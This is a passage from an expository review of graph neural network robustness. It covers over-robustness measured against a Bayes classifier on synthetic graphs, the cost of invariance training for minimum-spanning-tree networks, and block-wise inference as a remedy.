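Unlike with an altered digit, people cannot judge by eye whether adding a fifth edge to a node changes its class. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023), a separate paper from the adversarial training study described earlier, solves this by generating graphs from known probabilities. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. A node has about four neighbours on average, as in Cora.

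Because the probabilities are known, the best possible classifier (the Bayes classifier) can be calculated and used as the reference for the correct answer. Each neighbour from class A multiplies the odds that a node belongs to A by 0.63 / 0.15 = 4.2, and each neighbour from class B divides them by 4.2. If a node has three neighbours from A and one from B, the odds for A are about 4.2² ≈ 18 to 1, ignoring its attributes. Two more neighbours from B make the classes equally likely, and a third makes B the better answer by 4.2 to 1.

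A node's attributes are also evidence of its class. Gosch and colleagues varied the distance between the two classes' average attributes, measured in standard deviations of the noise. At a distance of 1.5, a typical node's attributes multiply the odds for its true class by about 3, which is weaker evidence than one neighbour provides. At a distance of 5, they provide almost as much evidence as nine neighbours.

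The table shows how often the most probable class changed when the researchers linked a node to others of the opposite class:

| Distance between classes | Best accuracy from attributes alone | 1 new edge | 2 new edges | 4 new edges | Degree plus 2 new edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 73.0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 76.5% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 58.1% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
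| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |

The last column uses the study's largest budget, which is similar to the one in the original Nettack experiments. Where edges matter most for the prediction, that budget changes the correct answer for nearly every node.

Gosch and colleagues then separate two kinds of failure. Write *f* for the model, *g* for the reference classifier, *G* for the original graph and $\hat{G}$ for the altered one. In both cases the model is right at first, so *f*(*G*) = *g*(*G*):

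| Failure | Reference answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Stays the same: $g(\hat{G}) = g(G)$ | Changes: $f(\hat{G}) \neq f(G)$ |
| Over-robust example | Changes: $g(\hat{G}) \neq g(G)$ | Stays the same: $f(\hat{G}) = f(G)$ |

A constant classifier has no adversarial examples, but it can have many over-robust examples. The Bayes classifier has neither, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict when the definition of robustness accounts for changes in the correct answer.

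The paper measures over-robustness as the share of a model's apparent robustness that lies beyond the point where the correct answer changes. If a model withstands five adversarial edges but the correct class changes at the fourth, that share is 40%. For a GCN on graphs with a class distance of 0.5, and a budget equal to each node's degree, the share was 30.3% under a weak attack that linked nodes to similar ones from the other class, and 11.4% under Nettack. Most of the measured robustness was therefore genuine, and a weak attack exaggerates the over-robust share. Model rankings stayed the same when the attack was strong, but could change considerably when it was weak.

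Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced the share under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. A standard GCN uses the attributes of a node's neighbours but not their known labels. Label propagation helps because it adds these labels, which the Bayes classifier also uses.

On real graphs there is no Bayes classifier to compare with. Gosch and colleagues found that at least half of the Cora-ML papers with a single neighbour kept their predicted topic through more than ten edge changes. They suspect over-robustness in the most stable cases, but this can't be confirmed because nobody knows when the correct topic changed.

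Calling all such stability a fault also faces a serious objection. The Bayes classifier assumes that every edge arose naturally, but fake edges, like fake friendships in credit scoring, can leave a hidden cause unchanged. In the example with odds of 4.2 to 1 for class B, the node would still belong to A if an attacker had added the three edges. If attackers always disguise A nodes as B nodes, A is the better answer when more than 38% of the nodes with this neighbourhood have been attacked.

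New edges can be genuine. A payment account should look more suspicious if it starts sending money to a known fraud ring or if a criminal takes it over. Whether a model should ignore new edges therefore depends on how they arose, which the graph alone may not show.

### One connecting edge or two

Graph algorithms avoid this ambiguity because the graph determines the correct answer. Dong and Qin (2026) used this fact in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* to test whether training a network to ignore additions that leave the correct answer unchanged also makes it ignore additions that change it.

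Their main task is to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all nodes with the lowest total weight. The network labels each edge as inside or outside the tree. If all weights differ, an edge is outside the tree exactly when it is the heaviest edge on some cycle.

Take a triangle with edges A–B of weight 2, B–C of weight 5 and A–C of weight 7. The tree consists of A–B and B–C, because A–C is the heaviest edge on the only cycle. Now add two nodes, D and E, joined by an edge of weight 1:

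| Edit | A–B | B–C | A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | In | In | Out |
| Connect C–D (weight 3) | In | In | Out |
| Connect C–D (weight 3) and B–E (weight 4) | In | Out | Out |
| Attach nothing, but lower A–C to weight 4 | In | Out | In |

A single connecting edge cannot be part of a cycle, because it is the only link between the original graph and the attached subgraph. All original labels stay the same, whatever the subgraph contains. Two connecting edges create the cycle B–C–D–E, on which B–C is the heaviest edge, so B–C leaves the tree. Dong and Qin prove that when a two-edge attachment changes any original label, it changes exactly one. If an original edge outside the tree enters it because its weight is lowered, exactly two labels change.

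They count a one-edge attachment as a violation if it changes any of the network's predictions for the original edges. For the other two edits, they measure the response rate, which is how often the network changes its prediction for at least one edge whose correct label changed. A network that ignored everything attached to the original graph would have perfect accuracy on unedited graphs and no violations, but its response rate for two-edge attachments would be zero.

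The main network is a graph transformer, trained on a million 16-node graphs, in which any part of a graph can exchange information directly with any other. In an initial test on 64-node graphs, attaching another 64 nodes by one edge changed at least one prediction on 53% to 66% of the graphs that the network had solved perfectly. Leaving out the connecting edge made almost no difference, so the added nodes themselves disturbed the network.

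### What invariance training cost

Dong and Qin then trained new copies with several invariance objectives, always using one-edge attachments. They trained some copies on the correct labels for the enlarged graphs, some with a penalty whenever predictions for the original edges differed between the two versions, and some with both. They also used a contrastive objective, which made the internal representation of each original edge similar in the two versions and different from those of other edges.

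These are the averages over three training runs, for graphs of 16 nodes with 16 more attached:

| Training | Violations | Response to two-edge attachments | Response to weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Labels for enlarged graphs | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Labels and strong penalty | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong penalty only | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
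| Contrastive, weak | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |
| Contrastive, strong | 0.91% | 69.4% | 99.5% |

Every objective reduced violations and hardly changed accuracy on unedited graphs, but also made the network miss many more answer-changing attachments. Out of the same 1,000 two-edge attachments, each network trained with one of these objectives failed to respond to 179 to 354 that the conventional network responded to. The reverse happened in only 6 to 16 cases.

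With the strong penalty alone, violations fell by 2.4 percentage points and responses fell by 31.6 points. If a violation and a missed response are equally harmful, this training is worthwhile only when harmless attachments outnumber answer-changing ones by more than about 13 to 1.

The weight edits revealed none of this, so a researcher who tested sensitivity only with them would have concluded that invariance training had not reduced it. The test needs to include edits that change the correct answer and resemble the edits used in training, because a network can learn to ignore material added to a graph while still reacting to changes in the original graph.

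The choice of objective mattered less than one might expect, since even ordinary supervised training on correctly labelled, enlarged graphs lowered the response to 76.9%. The attached part was irrelevant to the original labels in all of those graphs, so they gave the network no examples from which to learn when it would matter.

A message-passing network gained less. Its violations went from 8.3% to between 7.3% and 9.2%, and its response to two-edge attachments fell from 82.5% to between 64.4% and 78.9%. On graphs of 64 nodes, invariance training also hurt the transformer's accuracy and its response to weight edits, so the harm would have been obvious there without a special test.

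### Running the network block by block

A different way of running the same network shows that the trade-off is avoidable. A graph can be divided into blocks, pieces that stay connected when any single node is removed. The triangle A–B–C is one block. Attaching D and E by one edge adds new blocks but leaves the triangle unchanged, whereas attaching them by two edges merges everything into a single block.

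Dong and Qin ran the conventionally trained transformer on each block separately. A one-edge attachment leaves the network's input for each original block unchanged, so its predictions there stay the same apart from rounding. After a two-edge attachment, the network's input includes the whole new cycle, so its predictions can change.

Violations fell from 2.91% to zero. The response to two-edge attachments was 98.1%, the response to weight edits stayed at 99.5%, and accuracy barely changed. A network can therefore be both invariant and sensitive on this task. Running the invariance-trained networks in the same way also removed their violations, but recovered only part of the lost response. For the network trained with the strong penalty alone, the response rose from 66.0% to 74.8%.

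The method also worked for shortest paths, for which Dong and Qin trained a separate block-by-block network. It had no violations and responded to 94% to 98% of the answer-changing attachments on graphs it had solved. But the division into blocks comes from the mathematics of these two problems, and nobody has a comparable rule for dividing a citation or payment network into parts that can and cannot affect a label.

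The results are also limited because all the graphs came from one synthetic generator and no attacker chose the edits to fool the network. Both kinds of edit change the answer, but the two-edge attachments differ from the weight edits in more than attaching something. They also use unusually light connecting edges, and they push an edge out of the tree, while the weight edits bring one in. The experiment shows that the choice of test changed the verdict, but not which of these differences was responsible.

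### What this means for causal defences

Dong and Qin's contrastive objective borrows its form from a method with a causal motivation, but their training is not causal feature learning, since it neither assumes a causal model nor searches for a causal subgraph. The earlier method, from *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023), divides the input at each step of an algorithm into a part that determines the next step and a part that does not. For example, a sorting algorithm that begins by comparing the first two numbers takes the same first step on the lists 2, 1, 3 and 2, 1, 5, 3. The method changes the irrelevant part and trains the network to represent the step in the same way. Dong and Qin apply a similar loss to the final representation of each edge instead of to intermediate steps, so their results do not test the original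 method.

The underlying problem could still affect causal defences. If each kind of one-edge attachment counts as an environment, the original graph predicts its own labels perfectly in all of them. Ignoring whatever is attached is then an invariant rule across the training environments, and it fails only when a two-edge attachment appears. A model cannot learn this exception from data that never contain it, just as the planted-motif tests could not reveal that a model was counting triangles.

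IDEA trains under similar conditions, because its attack generator alters the graph while the loss keeps the original labels. This is appropriate if all new edges are fake, but if some are genuine and informative, the model may learn to ignore those too. The published tests of IDEA cannot show whether this happens, because they also score every prediction against the original label.

Some evidence suggests that invariant learning discards useful parts of the causal feature even without attacks. In *DivIL*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the term over-invariance for when a model keeps only a part of the invariant feature that is sufficient in training but not in a new environment. They found that the subgraphs CIGA selected tended to cover only part of the true motif, and that in molecules with several relevant subgraphs, CIGA usually concentrated on one. For example, a model that recognised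 a house motif only by its roof would still answer "house" if someone deleted the floor.

The proposed remedy adds a loss that keeps different examples distinguishable. On graphs whose motif and base matched 90% of the time in training, it raised the accuracy of one version of CIGA from 59.6% to 66.9%, although results varied by 5 to 7 points between runs. On six sets of drug molecules, the gains over CIGA were between 0.4 and 1.8 points. These gains could also come from the random edits that the added loss uses, so the evidence for over-invariance in graphs is mainly a set of example pictures. The study did not test attacks or edits that change the answer.

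A more direct remedy is to train on both kinds of change. For images, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both when a model trains on them together, but not when it trains on one after the other. The study also found that the algorithm from earlier work mislabelled some altered images, so it used human labels. Dong and Qin suggest training on attachments that change the answer but did not try it, and they leave open whether the resulting sensitivity would carry over to kinds of edit not included in training.

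The synthetic graphs of Gosch and colleagues are a practical starting point for testing defences such as IDEA. Researchers could train IDEA, ordinary adversarial training and an undefended GCN on the same graphs, then add edges one at a time and record when each model's prediction changes and when the Bayes classifier's does. They would need to run the test once with natural edges, where the Bayes classifier gives the right answer, and once with fake edges, where the original label remains correct. A defence that kept its predictions in both cases would have learned to ignore new edges whether or not they matter.
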